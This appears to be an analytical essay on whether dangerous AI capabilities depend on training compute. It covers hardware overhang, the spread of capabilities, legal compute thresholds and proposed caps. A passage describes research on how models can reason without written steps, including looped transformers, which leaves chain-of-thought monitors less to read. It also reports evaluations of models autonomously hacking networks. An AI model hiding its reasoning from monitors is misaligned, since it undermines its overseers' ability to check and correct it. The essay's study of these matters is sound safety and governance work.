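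Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A university group that found a method with a much better scaling law might get it working on the machines it had. The history of the transformer partly supports this. Its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but that gave them only a good translation system. The largest training run since then has used over 20 million times as much compute.

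Greenblatt's view seems more likely, because first versions of most technologies are inefficient. Even Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with scale. But an inefficient first version would only delay AGI that needs little compute, and Greenblatt's objection gives no reason to think such AGI is impossible.

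### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that a new method could use at scale immediately, without anyone building more. If training an AGI takes 10^23 FLOP, the overhang is very large. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at peak speed does 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to run a million AGIs at 10^14 FLOP/s each.

The stock is also growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, each quarter would add nearly 100 times as much as now. The later somebody discovers the algorithm, the more copies can run immediately, and the more people will own enough chips to run one.

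This reverses the usual relationship between compute and danger. If capability rises smoothly with compute, restricting chips limits it and everyone can see roughly what is coming. But if capability is limited by one missing idea, extra chips add little visible danger until somebody has the idea, and then all of them add to the danger at once.

An algorithm that works best at large scale would cause the biggest jump in capability if it were discovered after the hardware for it had been built. In the extreme formula of Cunningham and colleagues, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is stuck at 1 and a breakthrough raises it to a million, capability rises 100-fold when T is 100 and 10,000-fold when T is 10,000.

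Some people think it would be safer to develop AGI early, before the stock of chips grows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less overhang. Byrnes gives this argument very little weight because he estimates that there are already far more than enough chips. His reply is stronger on whether a careless group could run one AGI than on how many AGIs could be running within a week, since that number still rises with every chip.

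All of this assumes the new algorithm runs well on chips designed for today's networks. If the objection about sparse connections is right and each AGI needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the same 100,000 chips would run 1,000 AGIs instead of a million.

### What language models can show

Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is about 1/47,000 of the compute used in the largest known training run. He made the guess in 2025 and would not count that year's language models as AGI. Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, so Byrnes expects one new approach to bring a larger gain than all the progress they measured over eleven years. Gains of this size have been very rare, if they have happened at all.

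The record of past gains can't rule out a new kind of algorithm that needs little compute. Every measured gain comes from comparing two methods that researchers already had, nearly all of them within one family of neural networks trained to predict text. Only the switch from the LSTM to the transformer produced a gain of more than a hundredfold, and one case is a poor basis for estimating how often such changes happen. Byrnes also argues that the popular picture of language models improving through a long series of algorithmic advances is somewhat misleading, and that it is true only to the extent that language models depend on data and compute in ways a brain-like AI wouldn't.

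Byrnes himself uses one result from language models, the scaling curves that the Kaplan team published in 2020. LSTMs and transformers follow different scaling laws in those curves, which he takes as a sign that the next kind of algorithm will have its own. But his argument requires an algorithm whose advantage is already huge at 10^22 FLOP. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which is the best-measured example of a better scaling curve, was below tenfold at small scale and grew large only with a lot of compute.

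As part of his case for a new algorithm, he also predicts that language models will never reach AGI. His 2025 examples of what they couldn't do included founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. The compute argument doesn't depend on this prediction. Even if language models reach AGI with 10^27 FLOP, a method that needs only 10^23 FLOP could still exist, and language models might find it.

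Experiments on how well general learning algorithms do with limited experience would be more relevant than further scaling laws for text. In the discussion of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Byrnes said that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in about 30 hours, as teenagers do. The reply gave a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would need over 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla.

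## From dependence on compute to conclusions about danger

Suppose that the most valuable algorithms do pay off mainly at large scale, as the comparison between the LSTM and the transformer suggests. Anyone who concludes from this that danger will come from a few large developers is relying on a longer argument, which has three premises:

1. Serious harm requires an AI system whose capability is above some level.
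2. Training a system to that level takes a large amount of compute.
3. Only a few organisations have that much compute.

If all three premises hold, dangerous capabilities appear first at those organisations, and governments can watch for them there. Scale-dependence supports only the second premise, and rather weakly, because an algorithm that works best at 10^26 FLOP can still work well enough at 10^23 FLOP to cause harm.

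### The level at which harm begins

Some developers have tried to define dangerous levels of capability in advance. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

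A fixed level of capability describes some dangers quite well. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability or to automate a phishing campaign. Most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do the task at all, and further improvement adds little. But the paper points out that other dangers keep growing with capability, for example as an attacker can hit more targets or adapt better to active defenders, so they have no natural level. Some harms don't take much capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) noted that the models of the time were already producing discriminatory content and helping to suppress political views.

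The level of capability an attacker needs also changes over time, depending on what defenders do. An attack that succeeds against this year's software may fail once its owners have repaired it.

For harm that comes from a model's own misbehaviour, a fixed level is an even poorer fit. Fogelson and colleagues suggest measuring it as

expected harm = ε × r^t

where ε is the share of test tasks on which the model misbehaves, t is time in years and r is the yearly growth in the damage a single incident can do. Suppose developers halve ε every year while the possible damage triples. The test results get steadily better, but expected harm grows by 50% a year.

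The first premise is therefore reasonable for specific, testable tasks, but less so as a claim about danger in general.

### Narrow systems trained with little compute

The second premise is most doubtful for systems that do only one thing. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, and roughly a nine-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

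AlphaFold is an enormously beneficial research tool. But Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models of this general kind could also help somebody develop a weapon, and might not need much training compute. Most university departments could afford a training run that small, and no plausible limit on compute would affect it.

Turning a model's prediction into a weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which training compute doesn't supply. Specialised models also need specialised data, and Pilz and colleagues note that good data is often the deciding factor in such fields. Data for biological models may well be scarcer than chips.

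Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in general-purpose models that take a great deal of compute, with narrow systems as exceptions. This seems right for anything that requires planning across several fields. The exceptions still matter, because the danger claim covers every algorithm and every kind of harm, and a single dangerous model trained with 10^20 FLOP would make it false. A narrower claim about general-purpose systems could survive that. (It would not survive a general-purpose system that needed little compute, which Byrnes expects but nobody has built.)

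The two kinds of system can also work together. A general-purpose model might help an unskilled person use a narrow tool that used to require an expert. In that case, the general-purpose model is the part that took a lot of compute, and the person using it doesn't have to train it.

### How a capability spreads

Very few organisations can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but the third premise is about a level of capability, and the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, according to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues. They report that the computation that chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months. Together, those trends cut the cost about 160-fold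 in four years, which accounts for most of the fall.

Ho's best guess was that the compute requirement for language models falls tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. In the same review for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that if software progress is really fast, novices could afford to train a model that helps with bioweapons shortly after the leading developers first have one. The delay would be short only near the top of Ho's range. At the price Karpathy paid for chips, and with the chips running at half their peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. Better algorithms alone would take four years to cut that to $17,000 at tenfold a year, a little over two years at 50-fold, and 13 years at twofold.

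Most people who want a capability won't train a model. They can pay to use somebody else's through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can still refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

Open weights remove that control. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anybody can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues call such a release irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

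Running a downloaded model takes very little compute compared with training one. If a model with a trillion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train, generating a million tokens with it would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP (two per parameter for each token), or one fifty-millionth as much. Memory is more of an obstacle. The model fills a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it needs 13 H100s to hold it. Two rented servers with eight chips each would be enough, and they cost about $48 an hour at Karpathy's price.

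A capability can also spread through distillation, which gives a smaller model much of a stronger model's ability for a small fraction of the compute, or through theft of the model's weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. So the third premise may hold for training a model but not for using one. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, the number of organisations that could have trained it no longer limits who can use it.

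### How far open models trail the leaders

The leaders have a capability to themselves only until others catch up. Fogelson and colleagues write that developers of cheaper open models have matched expensive closed ones after a short delay, "often less than a year". They base this estimate on Epoch AI studies from 2024 and 2025, so it predates the models of 2026. They also call the evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking sparse and ambivalent.

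The leading companies are closer to each other than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. It treats each score as depending on the difference between the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at that rate.

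The scale also gives an idea of how much capability a lag represents. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon and found that 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in task length. An open model a year behind the leader would therefore manage tasks about an eighth as long, and one three months behind would manage tasks about 60% as long. A one-year lag can thus mean a large difference in capability, even though it gives a government little time to prepare.

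The true lag could be longer than it appears on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns in its review that some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that the improvement doesn't always carry over to real work. If developers trying to catch up do more of this, their models will appear closer to the leaders than they are. The leaders also have models that outsiders can't test. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) discusses a chart of OpenAI's pretraining results that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an internal model.

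### Old capabilities for many, new ones for a few

Cheaper training lets more people reach an old capability, but it also lets the leaders reach a new one. Pilz and colleagues describe both with one formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

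An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability would cost $5 billion today, that the cost falls fourfold a year, and that nobody changes their budget:

| Who is training | Budget | Years until they can afford the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $1 billion | 1.2 |
| Mid-sized company | $10 million | 4.5 |
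| Individual | $10,000 | 9.5 |

By the time the mid-sized company reaches the dangerous capability, the leading developer's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $500 billion at the start. The leader has kept its full advantage, but the capability has still spread. This supports the claim that leaders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, but not that they will be the only ones to reach it.

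Leading AI developers have increased their training budgets. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The leaders have also stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4. Bigger budgets, secrecy and scale-dependent algorithms all increase the leaders' advantage.

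Performance ceilings have the opposite effect: smaller developers catch up because the leaders have little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget now would improve accuracy very little.

### Whether small developers ever catch up

Fogelson and colleagues turn the idea of a ceiling into a theorem. They compare a leader whose training budget grows exponentially with a small developer whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the small developer's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency) still grows exponentially, only more slowly. A measure of performance P is "meek" if

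P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting amount C₀. In words, the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes. If it doesn't, the measure is "mighty".

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the limit. Under mild conditions on its shape, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Increasing C from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP raises log log C only from 3.8 to 4.1 (using natural logarithms).

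Two measures of the same models can fall on opposite sides of the line. Suppose that a task consists of many steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. It completes n steps without an error with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it completes half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) steps, or about 0.69/ε. Now let ε fall in proportion to C^(−0.1), starting at 10% for both developers, while effective compute grows fourfold a year for the small developer and 16-fold for the leader (these rates are invented):

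| Year | Small developer's errors per step | Leader's errors per step | Small developer's task length | Leader's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 5 | 5% | 2.5% | 14 steps | 27 steps |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.63% | 27 steps | 111 steps |
| 20 | 0.63% | 0.04% | 111 steps | 1,774 steps |

The gap in error rates peaks in year 5 and then shrinks towards zero, while the gap in task length keeps growing. Somebody could use this table to argue either that small developers are catching up or that they are falling further behind.

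The right measure depends on the danger. If an attack takes 100 steps, the leader can carry it out just before year 10 and the small developer just before year 20, and the leader's ability to do much longer tasks doesn't matter. Chess is a real example. Fogelson and colleagues note that, nearly thirty years after Kasparov's defeat, any budget smartphone can beat the world champion. Today's best engines are far stronger than the one on the phone, but a human would lose to either. The extra strength would matter against another engine, and it would similarly matter to an attacker who has to get past defenders with the newest models.

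The theorem is about the long run and gives no dates. Fogelson and colleagues stress that the gap typically widens before it closes, and that the period in between may be long. They also assume that everyone gets the benefit of better algorithms. Secret algorithms would slow the small developer down, but it would still catch up on a meek measure as long as some progress was shared. They say the same of scale-dependent algorithms, which in their framework act like faster growth in the leader's compute. So if algorithms depend on compute, a capability that is dangerous above a fixed level still spreads, but more slowly.

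### Defences built before the danger spreads

One reply is that a delay may be enough, because if the leaders discover a dangerous capability first, they can use their better models to prepare defences before anyone else has it. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest finding and repairing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even if progress reaches a limit and the others catch up, the leaders can still run more copies of their models and run them faster.

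For this to work, the leaders first have to notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities will become apparent only after a model is widely available. Other people then have to act on the warning, for example by installing repairs to old software. After the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published new tests of OpenAI's models in December 2026, the country's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If open models are less than a year behind, those organisations have months to do so.

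In some fields a head start may not help much. Pilz and colleagues think biology could favour attackers so heavily that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Attack and defence can also require different skills. Fogelson and colleagues point out that one model may be slightly better at finding vulnerabilities and another at fixing them, so having the more capable model overall doesn't guarantee a better defence.

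The reply is therefore fairly strong for software, where a repair can be copied to millions of machines, but weak for biology. The weakness in biology is concerning because narrow models need the least compute there.

People who worry mainly about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes have a related disagreement. Every additional developer with a capable model adds to the risk if one misbehaving system is enough for a catastrophe, but wide access may be protective if many well-behaved systems can jointly contain a bad one. Fogelson and colleagues leave the question open because the answer depends on the threat one has in mind.

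### Where the gains of 2026 came from

The December tests let us check the argument against a capability that plainly matters for safety. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The network had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). As recently as April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was reported to be the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

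Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. The conditions were favourable, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

A jump from no successes to nothing but successes doesn't require an enormous increase in capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills, where the differences were much smaller. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Average success in evading detection hardly changed, at 51% and 52%.

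Small improvements of this kind compound over a long attack. If an attack has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole attack 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because Irregular's tasks are not the steps of AISI's test, and a score of 100% can hide a larger improvement. Still, the arithmetic shows that nobody can infer a huge increase in training compute from the change in results.

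The tests fit the argument in one respect, since outside evaluators found a dangerous capability in a large developer's models. They can't confirm that OpenAI was the first to reach that capability, because AISI tested only OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later. It is also debatable whether the models have crossed the relevant level. OpenAI had said in August only that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

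Developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer. If a model can solve a hard problem without writing anything down, the monitor has less to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

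Pretraining uses a lot of compute, but better algorithms and better data also lower perplexity, so this evidence doesn't show that the danger comes from compute alone. OpenAI found that some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning too. Such a change may have played a part in GPT-6 Astra. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions press reports that the model is a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times. Looping gives the model more computation before each token without producing any text for a monitor to read.

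Looping also makes it harder to separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute. A network that goes through all its layers four times does about four times as many operations per token with the same number of parameters. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D for N parameters and D training tokens, counts each parameter once per token, so it would give about a quarter of the true figure. An outsider who didn't know about the loop would credit the algorithm with a gain that partly came from extra compute.

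### What undisclosed compute hides

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements and proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Raschka reads the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks perplexity is a better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

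That may be true, but perplexity can't confirm it without the matching figures for compute. Outsiders have only an estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and Epoch AI's review notes that too little is public about post-training compute to work out a trend. Two very different histories would fit the cyber results:

- OpenAI trained Astra with ten times as much compute as GPT-5.6 Sol and much the same methods. Another developer would then need roughly as much compute as OpenAI used for Astra.
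- OpenAI used about the same compute for both and found better methods. In that case, anyone who learned the methods could match Astra with the compute that Sol took, and more organisations could afford it.

The first history would support the argument for watching a few large developers, while the second would make the methods the important thing to protect. What happened was probably a mixture of the two, plus more reinforcement learning and better data, but nobody outside the company can work out the proportions.

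Publishing the training compute of both models, with pretraining and post-training listed separately, would show how much of the difference could be due to scale, but it would leave the second premise open. A successful training run shows that its compute was enough with the methods the developer had at the time. The 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra is therefore, at best, an upper limit on the compute its hacking abilities require, but the argument about danger depends on a lower limit.

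## What follows for limits on compute and on research

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to regulate, even though nobody knows how much of it a dangerous capability requires. Anyone who has read the paper describing an algorithm can use it, but AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies design and only a few factories can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, and leading developers need thousands of these chips. A developer can also calculate a training run's compute before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

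These advantages all make a limit on compute easier to enforce. But the limit can prevent harm only as long as the dangerous capability requires more compute than the limit allows, and better algorithms keep shortening that time.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must publish safety information about their new models and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing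 catastrophic risks.

Both laws use compute thresholds only to decide which developers have extra duties, not to limit how much compute anyone may use. The thresholds are a rather crude way to do this. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 when it came out in January 2025, but Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. California's definition of a frontier model doesn't cover most of the Claude models of 2026, because they took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

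The EU's rules allow for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate models that fall below it. The Act also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, which matters for distillation. But generating data takes far less compute than training the teacher. Limite, the small maths model described earlier, learned from about 26 billion tokens of solutions. A teacher with a trillion parameters could generate that many tokens with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 1/2,000 of its training compute if it took 10^26 FLOP to train.

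A badly placed threshold does limited damage if it only triggers testing and reporting, but more if the law relies on it to keep a capability from existing.

### How long a cap lasts

A compute cap forbids training runs above a certain size. Proposals for a worldwide cap go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Suppose that a capability needs R FLOP today, that the cap is L, and that the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The capability comes within the cap after

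years = ln(R/L) / ln(g)

If the capability needs 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, the requirement has to fall 100-fold. The table also covers a capability that needs as much compute as the largest known training run, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a much lower cap:

| Needed today (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Years at 1.5-fold a year | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
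| 9.4 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 16.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 10^26 | 10^22 | 22.7 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | 10^22 | 28.2 | 10.4 | 5.0 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap ten times stricter lasts only 2.1 years longer. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds seven years to the time in the first row, which is why some people who favour a cap also want to restrict research.

### The rate that applies under a cap

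A cap of 10^24 FLOP rules out larger training runs, so the relevant gain is the one a new method achieves in a run of that size. Published rates of algorithmic progress don't measure this gain. For the cap to fail in the first row, a new method has to do as well with 10^24 FLOP as today's methods do with 10^26.

Historical rates of algorithmic progress include the growing benefit of old methods as developers scaled them up, and a cap would stop that growth. Forethought calculated a doubling time of about 7 months when compute is growing, at which a 100-fold reduction in the compute needed takes just under four years. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the doubling time is 13 months and the reduction takes just over seven years. Even that pace depends on the switch to transformers, which has already happened. The experiment that combined old and new recipes and datasets at 10^19 FLOP found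 joint progress of 1.57-fold a year, and at that rate the cap would last about ten years.

Davidson points out that AI companies probably don't measure progress this way, and guesses that they measure it every few months. The older method in each comparison is then also a modern transformer, so the measured gain doesn't include the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A rate measured like this is a better guide to how fast developers are finding new methods. It still has to be adjusted for scale, because companies presumably care most about how a method performs in their largest runs.

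The adjustment may be small. Under the illustrative exponents from earlier, a gain grows with the new method's compute as C^0.2, so a method with a gain of 40 in a run of 10^27 FLOP would have a gain of 10 at 10^24. The cap would reduce the gain by three-quarters, but at threefold progress a year, developers would make up that factor of four in about 15 months. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low compared with the largest runs of 2026, but it is far above the compute used in most of the experiments on scale-dependence and a million times the 10^18 FLOP at which Forethought held compute fixed, so many methods that need scale would still have enough compute under the cap.

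Better data and distillation also lower the compute requirement, and a cap does little to stop either. Models trained before the cap would remain available as teachers for small models like Limite. But distillation mostly passes on what a teacher can already do, and under a cap the teachers would improve much more slowly. Distillation could therefore quickly undermine a cap meant to contain a capability that some model already has, but it is less of a threat to a cap that governments adopt before any model is dangerous.

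A cap on training also doesn't limit how long a model reasons before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in the compute used for this reasoning could undermine rules based on training thresholds. Developers can also improve their next model by training it on the results of the current model's long reasoning.

For pretraining alone, a rate between 1.5-fold and threefold a year seems more defensible at this scale than tenfold. The rate for overall capability could be much higher, because it also includes improvements in reasoning training and distillation. No published study has measured either rate at 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size would cost about $1.7 million at the price Karpathy paid for chips, assuming they run at half their peak speed, so a government could afford to measure both rates.

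### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Their draft has two thresholds:

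| Training compute | Rule | Approximate cost at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | $17,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | $1.7 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | |

The draft also caps post-training at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP. These rules are strict enough to prohibit training another model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025 that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows which scale is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

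To enforce the thresholds, coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside monitored facilities. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only two weeks to perform 10^22. Someone who stayed within the chip limit could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would take years to break the ban in secret. Several hidden clusters working together would shorten both times.

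The chip limit weakens over time as well. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the compute requirement falls threefold a year, and note that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. Sixteen chips would become five after one year and less than one after three. At 1.5-fold a year, reaching a single chip would take almost seven years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

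This is one of three reasons they give for restricting research too. Another is that progress sometimes comes in jumps, with little warning. Their example is the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated was equivalent to a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, or about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about alternatives to deep learning, which they think would probably need far less compute.

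The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models more capable and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they list other drawbacks of their plan. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be too high.

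### AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, takes almost the opposite approach to compute. The group is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* describes a course of events that the group recommends and calls Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

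According to Forethought, the largest training runs in the scenario grow a millionfold, from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. The countries in the deal slow algorithmic progress instead. Companies may still look for new algorithms, but they have to publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

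One reason to slow AI down while adding so many chips is that developers can make a model more capable by making it larger and still have it reason in readable text. A more efficient algorithm might instead have it reason in internal numbers that people can't follow. Another reason is the risk of a secret project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the group's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A stolen algorithm would speed up that project, and nobody could take it back.

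The plan would work for only a limited time. Astral Codex Ten accepts that chips and algorithms will keep improving until a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, at which point neither government could check what the other was doing. Stopping this progress entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. The plan is therefore to use the years gained to make AI safe, with the help of AI systems about as able as the best human experts.

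If the deal breaks down early, the extra chips become dangerous because they would speed up an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Banned algorithms would add to the danger because they would be public and ready to use.

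To deter cheating, each side in Plan A places its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well, and by then the American developer might already have copied its model elsewhere.

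Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of first banning new chip factories and data centres and letting capabilities rise slowly through software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects, so Forethought suggests favouring scale-dependent algorithms, which are of little use to a project with few chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed something similar and guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

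### What scale-dependence changes

Forethought concludes from the evidence on scale-dependence that a ban on research is less necessary under a cap like MIRI's than it seemed. If most past progress came from algorithms that became more useful as compute grew, the threefold yearly fall overstates how fast a cap would lose its effect. Forethought also concludes that slowing down algorithms under a plan like AI 2040 is harder than expected. More compute makes scale-dependent algorithms more valuable and easier to notice, so researchers will find it hard to avoid discovering them.

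The conclusion about the cap is correct, but it answers only one of the three reasons Scher and colleagues give for restricting research, and it may strengthen another. They estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives 352-fold at about 10^22 FLOP, well below the cap. If that is even roughly right, one new architecture with a comparable advantage over the transformer could reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to below 10^24. A cap that would have lasted through ten years of slow progress would then fail as soon as developers adopted the new architecture. Researchers have found only one change of that size since 2012, so nobody can reliably estimate the probability of another.

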